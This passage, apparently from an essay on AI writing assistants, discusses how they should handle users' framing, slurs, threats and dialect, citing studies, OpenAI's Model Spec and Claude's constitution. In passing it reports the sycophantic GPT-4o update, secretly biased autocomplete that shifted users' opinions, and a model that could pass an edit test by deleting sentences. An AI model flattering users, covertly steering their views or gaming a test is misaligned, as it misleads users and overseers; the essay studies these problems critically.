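People tend to describe their opponents' framing as factually wrong. Someone could say that "illegal alien" is false because overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation, not a crime. Someone else could say that "undocumented" is false because many of the people it describes have passports and expired visas. Both have a point, but the two sides disagree about how to regard these people, not about what papers they hold, so neither argument will change anybody's vocabulary.

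A rough test is whether the writer's own allies would accept some evidence as decisive. Hale's enemies can look up the verdict and, if they are honest, stop saying "convicted", but no record could settle whether a tax cut is "relief". Any spec that requires a model both to correct false premises and to stay neutral on politics needs a test of this kind. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, "the failed hotel scheme" might be a claim about budgets and occupancy or just a way of saying that the writer hates it.

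### Slurs and threats

Suppose someone asks the assistant to shorten a message that calls a neighbour a slur and ends "get out of this building or I'll make you". Declining isn't paternalism, because it is for the neighbour's good rather than the writer's, although a developer who also wanted to save the writer from arrest would have a mixed motive. Mill's harm principle allows even compulsion here, and declining to help with a message is far milder. Feinberg's comparison of a person to a sovereign state doesn't help the writer either, because a state's authority stops at its border and the writer has no such authority over the neighbour.

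However, an objection can be free of paternalism and still be wrong. The harm has to be likely, and the words alone often don't show whether it is. Mill thought people should be free to write in the press that corn dealers are "starvers of the poor", but that the state could punish someone for saying the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The message to the neighbour might be dialogue from a novel, or evidence that the neighbour himself wants to quote to the police, in which case every word has to stay as it is. If the assistant can't tell, it should ask.

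Politer wording can also leave the harm in place. "It would be best for everyone if you moved out by Friday" is politer than the original but still a threat, and perhaps more useful to the person making it. Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022) similarly argues that software that sanitises racists' writing will "confuse their readers" about what they intend. The assistant should therefore refuse to help with a real threat rather than soften it.

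A slur inside a legitimate message is a harder case. If a tenant's noise complaint uses one for the man upstairs, the assistant could shorten the complaint, leave out the slur and tell the tenant that it did. But the slur is a good reason to doubt the complaint, and the landlord wouldn't see it. Leaving it out openly is probably still the best of several poor options, because the tenant can put it back and could easily have removed it without an assistant.

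### Asking people to think again

Twitter tested a gentler approach in early 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment with 219,052 users who tried to post replies that an algorithm classed as offensive. The algorithm screened for things like threats, sexual harassment and attacks on individuals, so it had little to do with political vocabulary. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw a prompt that displayed their reply and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. The others posted as usual.

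People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared a sample of 100 revisions with the originals and found that 37 were less offensive, 3 were more offensive and 60 were about as offensive as before, often because the writer had put asterisks in a swear word or changed nothing that mattered. By that estimate, the prompt led to a less offensive reply about 8% of the time.

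Over the six weeks, users who could get the prompt posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, or an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2. They posted about as many replies in total, so the prompt didn't drive them away. They also seemed to start fewer offensive replies later. But people became more likely to ignore the prompt as they saw it more often. The researchers, who all worked for Twitter at the time, also counted offensive replies with the same algorithm that triggered the prompts. If it missed offensive words disguised with asterisks, some of the measured improvement isn't real.

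A 6% reduction is small, but it required only a moment from each writer and took nothing away from anyone. Seven in ten went ahead without changing anything, which is disappointing if the aim was to stop abuse, but it also shows that people felt free to say no.

Whether such a prompt is fair depends on who gets it. Human raters agreed that 95% of a sample of the flagged replies were toxic, but the raters didn't know the people involved, and friends often insult each other. Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associate African American English (AAE) with words like "aggressive". A classifier with the same bias would repeatedly flag friendly messages from AAE speakers, and prompting them to reconsider those messages would amount to correcting their dialect.

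Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, went further by offering people new wording. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them argue in an online chat. In half of the pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. At intervals it held back that person's message and proposed three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

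Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. This mainly benefited the people the writers were arguing with, who rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. These partners were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' right to their views, and about 6 points more willing in the longest chats. The writers didn't enjoy the conversation more, but they also became more willing to respect the other side. Neither side's opinions about guns changed more than they did in unassisted chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

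This is the best evidence that an assistant can improve how people disagree without changing what they disagree about. But the check on content was fairly crude. Argyle and colleagues showed that the rewritten messages covered the same topics, and a message can stay on the topic of background checks while conceding half the argument. Someone who thinks the other side is acting in bad faith would also be saying something untrue if they sent "I can see you care a lot about this issue". The writers were protected against this because they saw their own sentence next to the alternatives and chose. If the assistant had swapped the sentence without asking, the partner would have been responding to courtesy the writer never offered.

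### Google's inclusive warnings

Most unrequested advice about framing concerns much milder words. On 31 March 2022, Google (2022) announced that Google Docs would start suggesting "more inclusive words or phrases", along with other style advice, such as on concision. The feature was on by default for many business, enterprise and education customers, but users could turn it off. Flagged words had a purple underline, and clicking it showed a short explanation and a suggestion to accept or reject.

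Some of the suggestions were sensible, such as "police officers" for "policemen", but others were not. Google Docs suggested "property owner" for "landlord", and Vice found that it flagged "Motherboard", the name of the website where Vice's reporters worked. It also suggested changing President Kennedy's inaugural address to say "for all humankind". When the reporters pasted in an interview in which David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, uses racial slurs and talks about hunting Black people, the software flagged nothing.

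The Washington Times (2022) reports that by 25 April Google had paused the inclusive-language suggestions to check whether they "over or undercorrect certain phrases". In May, Google paused the rollout of the whole set of writing features.

The mistakes made the feature easy to mock, but a current model would identify Motherboard as a website and rate Duke as worse than Kennedy. Some of the criticism would still apply to a more accurate version, which would be harder to mock but would also have a slant. In The Telegraph's *Big Brother (sorry, Big Person) is correcting you on Google* (2022), the economic policy scholar Lazar Radic called the feature nudging by people who presume to know better than the writer what is good for the writer and for society. Sam Bowman, a magazine editor, complained about "an unwanted political/cultural slant" in what should be a neutral product.

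The simplest defence of suggesting words came from Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education, who told The Washington Times that suggestions are fine and the problem starts when institutions require them. There is also decent evidence that some of the words matter. *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?*, a 2016 review, reports that when writers use masculine forms for everybody, readers think of men more than women. *Beyond She and He*, from 2025, adds that naming both sexes or using a neutral form reduces this effect. A police chief who advertises for "policemen" may put women off without meaning to, and would probably be grateful to have the word pointed out. Radic's complaint about knowing what is good for the writer doesn't apply here, because the suggestion is mostly for the applicants' benefit.

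The suggestion to replace "landlord" with "property owner" can't be defended in the same way, because it makes the sentence less accurate. A person who owns the house they live in is a property owner but not a landlord. In a letter about rising rents, the change would also remove the reference to the relationship the writer is complaining about. This suggestion has little in common with the one about "policemen", and a feature that marks both with the same purple line invites users to dismiss both.

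### What people call themselves

Google Docs also suggested replacing "housewife" with "stay-at-home spouse". Radic asked what should happen if a defendant really was a housewife "and refers to herself as such". This is a good question because a word that is careless when applied to someone else can be accurate as a self-description.

Suppose a cover letter begins "After twelve years as a housewife, I am looking for part-time work." Replacing "housewife" to protect women from a stereotype would mean correcting the applicant's description of her own life. This case is closer to "they parents" than to "illegal aliens", and the argument for leaving the word alone is stronger, because she is the best authority on what she was. Similarly, many autistic people call themselves autistic and dislike "person with autism", which well-meaning editors sometimes prefer.

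Some people also describe themselves with a word that would be a slur if anyone else used it. An assistant can't check who is typing, but "as a" or "we" before the word is reasonable evidence that the user belongs to the group, and believing a few people who are lying does less harm than lecturing everyone who is telling the truth. The assistant doesn't have to use the word itself.

### Expressions that hurt some readers

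Many mental health organisations recommend "died by suicide" instead of "committed suicide", because people associate "commit" with crimes and sins. Suicide was a crime in England until 1961. Google's style guide for developers also advises against "crazy", "insane" and "dumb", according to The Washington Times.

Unlike "illegal alien", "committed suicide" rarely expresses a position. Most people write it because they grew up with the phrase. They would lose almost nothing by changing it, and many have no idea that it bothers anyone, so pointing it out is more useful than it is for "they parents". If a manager asks for help shortening a notice to staff about a colleague's death, the assistant could mention that some bereaved people find the phrase painful and offer the alternative, since the manager would almost certainly want to know.

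The writer may also be bereaved. When a father is writing his son's eulogy, the assistant should leave his words as they are and not comment on his terminology.

Pain of this kind is a reason to tell the manager, but it doesn't justify overruling anyone. If any reader's hurt feelings counted as harm in Mill's sense, every reader could veto every writer. The reason to mention it also gets weaker as fewer people share the feeling. For example, an assistant doesn't need to cite a style guide for software developers to someone emailing a friend about "a crazy week".

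### Suggestions can change what people think

Suggestions that a user is free to ignore are mostly harmless when they concern grammar, but may not be when they concern opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which offered to complete their sentences whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

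The assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue its side. Laziness explains only part of this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those whose views it contradicted, only 30% thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

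Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a larger follow-up in March 2026, with over 2,500 people and more serious topics, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased suggestions moved people's views almost half a point on a five-point scale toward the assistant's position. People who accepted none of the suggested text shifted too.

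The researchers told people about the bias before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, and whole arguments are a much stronger influence than one noun. Nobody has shown that underlining "illegal aliens" changes anyone's view of immigration. But the results undermine two assurances that work well for dialect. The first is that a suggestion has no effect if the user declines it. This holds for an applicant who declines "their parents", but a writer who declines a political suggestion may still have moved a little toward it. The second is that telling the user about a change removes most of what was wrong with making it silently. People who knew about the political slant still shifted their views toward it. Since a popular assistant makes the same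 suggestion to everyone, a developer with a preference about immigration could influence a lot of voters without changing a word any of them wrote.

Argyle's chat assistant had no such effect on views about guns, probably because it proposed better manners and never argued for either side.

### What an assistant can do about framing unasked

None of this supports silently changing a user's framing. If the user's view is acceptable, the assistant shouldn't alter it, and if the message is a threat, better wording doesn't help the victim. Leaving out a slur comes closest to a defensible change, and the assistant has to tell the user it has done so. Otherwise, it can point out a checkable error or mention once that a phrase may hurt the people who will read it.

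The experiments on opinion suggest that an assistant should raise an objection to framing after the user has finished writing, in a sentence below the text. The assistants in those experiments completed people's sentences as they wrote, which seems a bad idea on any political subject. The assistant should also apply the same standard to both sides, which a developer can test with pairs of letters that differ only in their politics. If it questions "illegal aliens" in one letter but not "concentration camps" for detention centres in the other, the developer has built in an opinion, even if unintentionally.

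For the letter to the newspaper, then, the reply might be:

> Here's your letter at 150 words. As far as I know, a court acquitted Dana Hale, so you may want to check "convicted" before you send it.

The hotel's guests are still "illegal aliens", because that is what the writer called them.

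## What published specs say and what training teaches

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance that their models shouldn't make edits nobody asked for. An assistant that followed either company's document closely would cut the cover letter to 80 words and probably leave "I been" and "they parents" in it. It might still change those phrases, because neither company's guidance on editing covers whether a dialect form counts as an error. A spec also has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and if the people who judge the model's answers prefer Standard English, the model can learn to rewrite the letter anyway.

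### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first draft in May 2024, lists "Be as helpful as possible without overstepping" among the default behaviours. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a separate section, "Avoid overstepping", on requests to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it. Under this section, the assistant should change only what it was asked to change, though it may alert the user to a possible error.

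OpenAI illustrates this with a short program that contains a misspelled function name. The user asks for type annotations, which label the kinds of data a program handles. In the good reply, the assistant adds the annotations, leaves the misspelling alone and mentions it below the code. In the bad reply, it fixes the misspelling without telling the user. This is a strict standard, because the program won't work until somebody fixes the name. If an assistant should leave that error alone, it has little justification for changing "they parents".

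Another example in the 2025 version involves the word "Massachusetts". OpenAI rejects both a reply that explicitly corrects the user and one that works the correction into the answer (a recast). It wants the assistant to just match the user's casual tone. This goes further than the editing rule, because a recast doesn't change the user's text.

The section of OpenAI's spec called "Highlight possible misalignments" gives the assistant more freedom to speak up when a user's approach may not get them what they want. The assistant should assume that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement, unless there is evidence otherwise. It can raise a concern without preaching, and should then respect the user's decision. Elsewhere in the spec, OpenAI has the assistant add a note about the slogan "All lives matter".

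Delpit would probably like the assumption about self-improvement, but Baker-Bell would ask who decided what counts as improvement. A model trained mostly on Standard English may treat writing more of it as an improvement by default. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts example, since a user who wants to improve might welcome a correction. The best way to reconcile them is to consider the stakes, since someone might miss out on a job because of how they word a cover letter, but not because of how they word a question to a chatbot.

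OpenAI has revised the spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for "convicted fraudster" but not for "they parents". A much larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer.

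That could mean what this applicant prefers or what most people prefer, and the second reading would let the majority's preference decide everyone's wording. The passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* favour the first. OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is substituting its own judgement, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user may come to regret an angry email, the model can raise the possibility, but it mustn't act as though the user had already made the choice it predicts. This is close to Shiffrin's view. Even if a model correctly predicts that the applicant would choose "their parents", the applicant hasn't yet made that choice.

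The last of the five values, care, gives little support for silent rewriting. Newsroom America reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Standard English is the professional norm for cover letters, but the spec is about how the model should behave, and a professional editor normally shows any changes to the person who will sign the letter.

The new version also has rules about memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises for German IT staff. A model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says it is one, and inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. So an applicant who asked for Standard English in last week's letter hasn't asked for it in today's message to a cousin. The rule is less helpful when the applicant has answered a flag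 with "leave it". That answer strictly covered only one letter, so the assistant might flag the same two phrases again next time. It would do better to apply the refusal to similar letters, because if it guesses wrong, the applicant only misses a suggestion they can still ask for.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email illustrates this, because hardly anyone objects to being asked whether they're sure. A letter containing "they parents" would have been a more useful example.

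### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. It relies less on rules than OpenAI's spec does, and more on describing the judgement and character Claude should have. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's October revision widened this difference.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its example, a user who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for 80 words hasn't asked for a different voice. Anthropic also says that a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

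Claude also has to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life, and to care about the user's long-term wellbeing. Anthropic describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It wants Claude to be forthright, which means volunteering information the user would probably want.

Defenders of all four positions could find something to quote in the constitution. Delpit's side would choose the passages on wellbeing, and the anti-paternalists would choose those on autonomy. The constitution names the considerations but mostly leaves Claude to weigh them. This lets Claude handle situations that nobody at Anthropic thought of, but it also means an applicant can't look up how Claude will treat their letter.

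| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of an edit | Change only what the user asked for (2025) | Read the request neither too literally nor too liberally |
| Another problem in the text | The assistant may alert the user (2025) | Claude should point it out but needn't fix it |
| Long-term interests | Assume that users want to learn and improve (2025) | Give weight to wellbeing |
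| Deciding for the user | Risks paternalism (2026) | Paternalism is disrespectful |
| Whether a dialect form is an error | No answer in the editing guidance (2025) | No answer in the editing guidance |

### Bugs and dialect forms

Both companies use programming examples to explain what an assistant should do about a problem the user didn't mention. Programming is a convenient choice because running the code can show whether something is wrong. A misspelled function name breaks the program for everyone, whoever wrote it. There is no such test for a phrase like "they parents", which works perfectly well for some readers and badly for others.

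A model that learned from these examples may well leave the applicant's phrases in the letter. But it may also report them as errors, because it learned to report errors. That produces the bad flag from earlier, in which the assistant told the applicant that "they parents" was a grammar mistake.

Other parts of the two documents come a little closer to addressing the question. The 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to treat each accent in spoken conversation as a standard way of talking, and not to reduce language varieties to exaggerated traits. That is good advice for the assistant's own speech, but it has no bearing on editing. In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity". This value covers the worry that everyone's prose will drift toward the same style. But a person or model grading thousands of edited letters may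 not see that a possessive pronoun has anything to do with the world's diversity.

One sentence in either document would fix this. The companies had few places to look for one, because little independent guidance exists on writing specs, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

### What training rewards

OpenAI admits in both documents that its models don't yet fully follow the spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the well-known April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the spec prohibited sycophancy. Training had rewarded answers that people liked, including flattering ones.

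Reward models can also penalise dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested them on matched texts in African American English (AAE) and Standard English, with some of the AAE texts machine-translated and others written by people. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred when the texts were in AAE, and they often scored AAE texts lower than the matched Standard English ones. They also tended to score Standard English replies higher when the user's message was in AAE.

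The preference about replies may do little harm, since most of the AAE speakers in Basoah's experiment also preferred an assistant that used Standard English. The lower scores for AAE texts are more worrying for the applicant. The edited letter is the assistant's answer, so a reward model that scores AAE lower will give a lower score to the version that kept the applicant's words.

The bias doesn't have to be large. Reward models usually treat a difference between two scores as a statement about probability:

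chance that judges prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the judges see two 80-word versions of the letter that differ only in dialect and choose the Standard English one 60% of the time.

 The gap between the two scores is then about 0.41. Developers normally train the assistant to raise its score while penalising it for straying from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this ends with:

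new odds of making the change = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so an assistant that used to standardise one letter in ten now standardises 87% of them. With β at 1, it standardises only 14%. Real training rarely reaches the theoretical result, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among judges can lead an assistant to standardise most letters.

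The same formula can work in the applicant's favour. If the judges noticed unrequested changes in one version and preferred the faithful version 60% of the time, the stronger training would cut the share of letters with such changes from one in ten to about one in 500. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether developers ask judges which letter is better or which one did what the user asked.

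Replacing human judges with AI models that apply a written spec doesn't remove the problem. All 19 models in Törnberg's tests rated AAE writers as less hireable. If such a model were asked which cover letter helps the applicant more, it might choose the one in standard English and cite the applicant's wellbeing.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including African American English, Indian English and Nigerian English. The replies kept features of standard American English far more often than features of the nonstandard varieties. Native speakers also rated replies to the nonstandard varieties as more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending than replies to the standard ones. Asking the models to imitate the user's style made the stereotyping worse.

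Those two models are long out of date. Newer ones interpret dialects more accurately, and Fleisig's findings about condescension may no longer hold. But studies by Törnberg and by De Timmerman's team found that more recent models still lean toward Standard English. Neither study tested whether a current assistant would change "they parents" when asked only to shorten a letter, though a developer could check this in an afternoon.

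### A thousand cover letters

An assistant can't tell who sent the letter, so its response is in effect a policy for everyone who might have sent it. Claude's constitution suggests imagining everyone who could plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall. This is easier with numbers, and the ones below are all invented.

Suppose 1,000 people each send this letter and ask for 80 words. If they thought about it, 600 would want Standard English. Of those, 400 meant to write it and missed the two phrases, and 200 don't know that employers might mind. The other 400 people want the phrases kept. Most of them chose the wording, and a few have pasted in dialogue from a story or an example for a class.

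Getting Standard English is worth 10 points to each person who wants it, and losing their own wording costs 10 points to each person who doesn't. The assistant can do one of four things:

- It can say nothing, which scores 0 because everyone gets what they asked for and no more.
- It can add a flag. Of the 600, 80% act on it, and the other 400 lose 1 point each to irritation.
- It can ask a question before shortening the letter. Now 95% of the 600 get what they want, but all 1,000 people lose 2 points by having to wait and answer, and the 400 are still irritated.
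- It can rewrite the phrases silently. All 600 benefit. Half of the 400 notice and change the phrases back, and the other 200 send a letter they didn't want.

The flag scores 4,800 − 400 = 4,400, and the silent rewrite scores 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000. The table shows how the scores change with the share of people who want Standard English.

| Share who want Standard English | Silence | Flag | Question | Silent rewrite |
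|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 2,600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 0 | 4,400 | 3,300 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 0 | 6,200 | 5,400 | 7,000 |

Silently rewriting nonstandard wording does better than flagging it when more than two-thirds of senders want Standard English. The share could plausibly be that high for cover letters, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out silent rewriting. Close to 100% of senders want a typo like "parnets" corrected, which explains why few people mind when an assistant fixes one without asking.

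But the result also depends on how many people notice a silent rewrite and how many ignore the flag. If nobody notices the rewrite, which seems plausible for people in a hurry, the threshold rises from 67% to 82%. The rewrite comes out ahead mainly because some people ignore the flag, so improving the flag helps applicants more than guessing better what they want. If the assistant instead puts a second, Standard English version under the first, and 95% of those who want it use it, the threshold becomes 89%, even if half of those who don't want it would still notice a silent rewrite.

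It is better for the assistant to say nothing about the wording when fewer than about one person in nine would want the change, or when using Standard English wouldn't benefit the sender, as in a message to a cousin.

Feinberg would object to the whole calculation because it assumes that the 600 who would have agreed lose nothing by being overruled. He thought that a person's authority over their own affairs didn't depend on what other people would choose. Adding everyone's points together also hides the fact that the losses from silent rewriting fall mostly on people who use a dialect on purpose. A developer who shares either concern should reject the silent rewrite even at 90%. A developer who shares neither should at least ask users what the real share is, since the model's own estimate may come from the same preference for Standard English that caused the problem.

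### A draft rule

A developer could add something like this to a spec:

> When a user asks you to edit, shorten or reformat their text, change only what the request requires. A form that follows the rules of a dialect is not an error. If you can't tell whether something is a dialect form or a slip, keep it. If you have to restructure a sentence, keep the user's dialect, register and framing where you can. You may fix an obvious typing slip if you say so. You may mention the user's wording once if a likely reader may hold it against them, something important depends on it, and the user may not have noticed. Put the note outside the text, describe how readers may react, and offer another version. If the user declines, drop the subject. If the user asks for Standard English, provide it without a lecture.

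The rule permits the assistant to flag problems but doesn't require it to. Saying that it "should" flag them would help an applicant who missed a line. But a model rewarded in training for finding things to mention would soon comment on word choices as minor as "kids".

An assistant that follows the sentence about doubtful cases will sometimes leave a real slip in the letter. That seems better than correcting something the user meant, because the user might notice their own slip but wouldn't know to look for a change the assistant made.

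A rule's authority also matters. OpenAI ranks the instructions in its spec, and the two lowest ranks are user-level defaults and, below them, guidelines. A user-level default applies unless a user or developer explicitly overrides it, while context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic. This usually makes sense because it lets people get what they want without spelling it out.

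It could have the opposite effect for dialect. If keeping the user's dialect were only a guideline, a model could decide that the context of a job application overrides it and write "their parents" based on a guess about what applicants want. So this rule belongs one rank higher, where the applicant can still override it by typing "use Standard English".

### Training a model to follow it

What the reward model has learned can conflict with a rule in a spec, so the developer needs to change the training data as well. The obvious way is to collect preference judgements on pairs of edits that differ only in dialect. Raters should prefer the version that keeps "they parents" when the user asked only for a shorter letter, and the other version when the user asked for Standard English. The developer needs both kinds of pair, because with only the first, the model might learn that AAE is always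 better and start refusing to translate it, which would let down the people Delpit was worried about.

The developer should also include pairs without dialect, such as letters by a banker who writes "utilise". Otherwise the model may learn to preserve only AAE and keep changing everyone else's writing.

AAE speakers should write many of the examples. Machine translations tend to use too many dialect features, and a model trained on them might recognise only a caricature. AAE speakers should also judge the answers, since they're better placed to tell a dialect form from a mistake and to notice when an edit changes the meaning of stressed BIN. But they won't agree about what an assistant should do, as Basoah's participants didn't, and three raters can't represent millions of people. It would be more useful to ask each rater what they would want done with their own letter, and to keep the disagreements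 in the data.

Then the developer has to check whether any of it worked. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's spec, and a test of edit scope would fit naturally into a collection like that. It could use several hundred letters, each with a narrow request such as "cut this to 80 words" or "put this in bullet points". For every letter, the tester counts the dialect forms that the task left room to keep, and then how many of them the model changed:

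unrequested change rate = forms changed without need / forms the model could have kept

The tester should compare this rate with the rate for informal Standard English, such as "kids". If the model changes 20% of both, it edits too heavily in general. If it changes 20% of the AAE forms but only 2% of the informal Standard English ones, the problem is specific to AAE.

A model could pass this test by deleting the awkward sentence. The instruction "cut this to 80 words" allows it to drop the line about parents, and a model biased against the phrase may treat that line as the least important. So the tester needs a second copy of each letter in Standard English, to check whether the model cuts the same sentences from both. The tester also needs to compare how often the model flags each kind of language, because an assistant that never changes a word but comments on AAE five times as often as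 on business jargon would get a perfect score for editing and still be insulting.

Finally, the test should include a typo such as "parnets", because an assistant trained hard against making unrequested changes may also fail to mention a typo in a message to an employer.

### What an operator may impose

Most of these rules are defaults that an operator can change. In the 2025 Model Spec, instructions from the operator, whom OpenAI calls the developer, outrank the user's. If a recruitment site tells the model to put every letter into Standard English and an applicant asks it to keep "they parents", the model should follow the site's instruction. OpenAI allows developers this much control because it expects those who restrict their users too much to be less competitive.

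That argument is reasonable for restrictions people can see. If a site refuses to write letters longer than a page, applicants who want two pages will go elsewhere. But applicants who don't notice a silent rewrite have no reason to leave. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of a developer's instructions and that users and developers may want different things. Many users also can't switch, because a school or employer chose the software.

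Anthropic tells Claude to treat an operator like a relatively trusted employer, and to follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason even if the operator doesn't give one. But operators can't turn Claude against users by having it demean them or deceive them in ways that damage their interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

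On this basis, an operator may choose the kind of English its product writes. A newspaper can enforce its house style, a language school can correct everything, and a recruitment site can offer only Standard English. The recruitment site has a decent business reason for this if its clients reject letters with nonstandard grammar. An operator may also switch off flags, since a company that sells a tool for shortening text doesn't have to offer advice about employers.

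But the site shouldn't have the assistant hide the conversion. One line above the text box, "We put all letters into Standard English", would be enough, and an applicant who dislikes it can write the letter somewhere else. If the site doesn't tell applicants, the assistant should. An operator that forbids the assistant to mention the conversion is asking it to help mislead applicants about their own letters.

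Operators also shouldn't single out one dialect. "Use Standard English" applies to a Glaswegian and a Texan alike, even if some people have to change their language much more than others. A model should decline an instruction like "Correct Black slang" because it targets one group. Anthropic rules out helping operators illegally discriminate against users based on protected characteristics. Race is a protected characteristic, though dialect usually isn't, and an instruction aimed at African American English would mostly affect Black users.

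The question is harder when the assistant can't tell whether there is a user. OpenAI notes that a model working inside someone else's software may not know whether a separate person will see what it writes. A request to shorten the letter might come from the applicant, or from a recruiter's program that summarises hundreds of letters for a manager. If the program's summary changes "they parents trust me" to "their parents trust me" inside quotation marks, it misquotes the applicant, and neither the applicant nor the manager can find out. When the assistant can't tell where a request comes from, it should leave quoted words unchanged.
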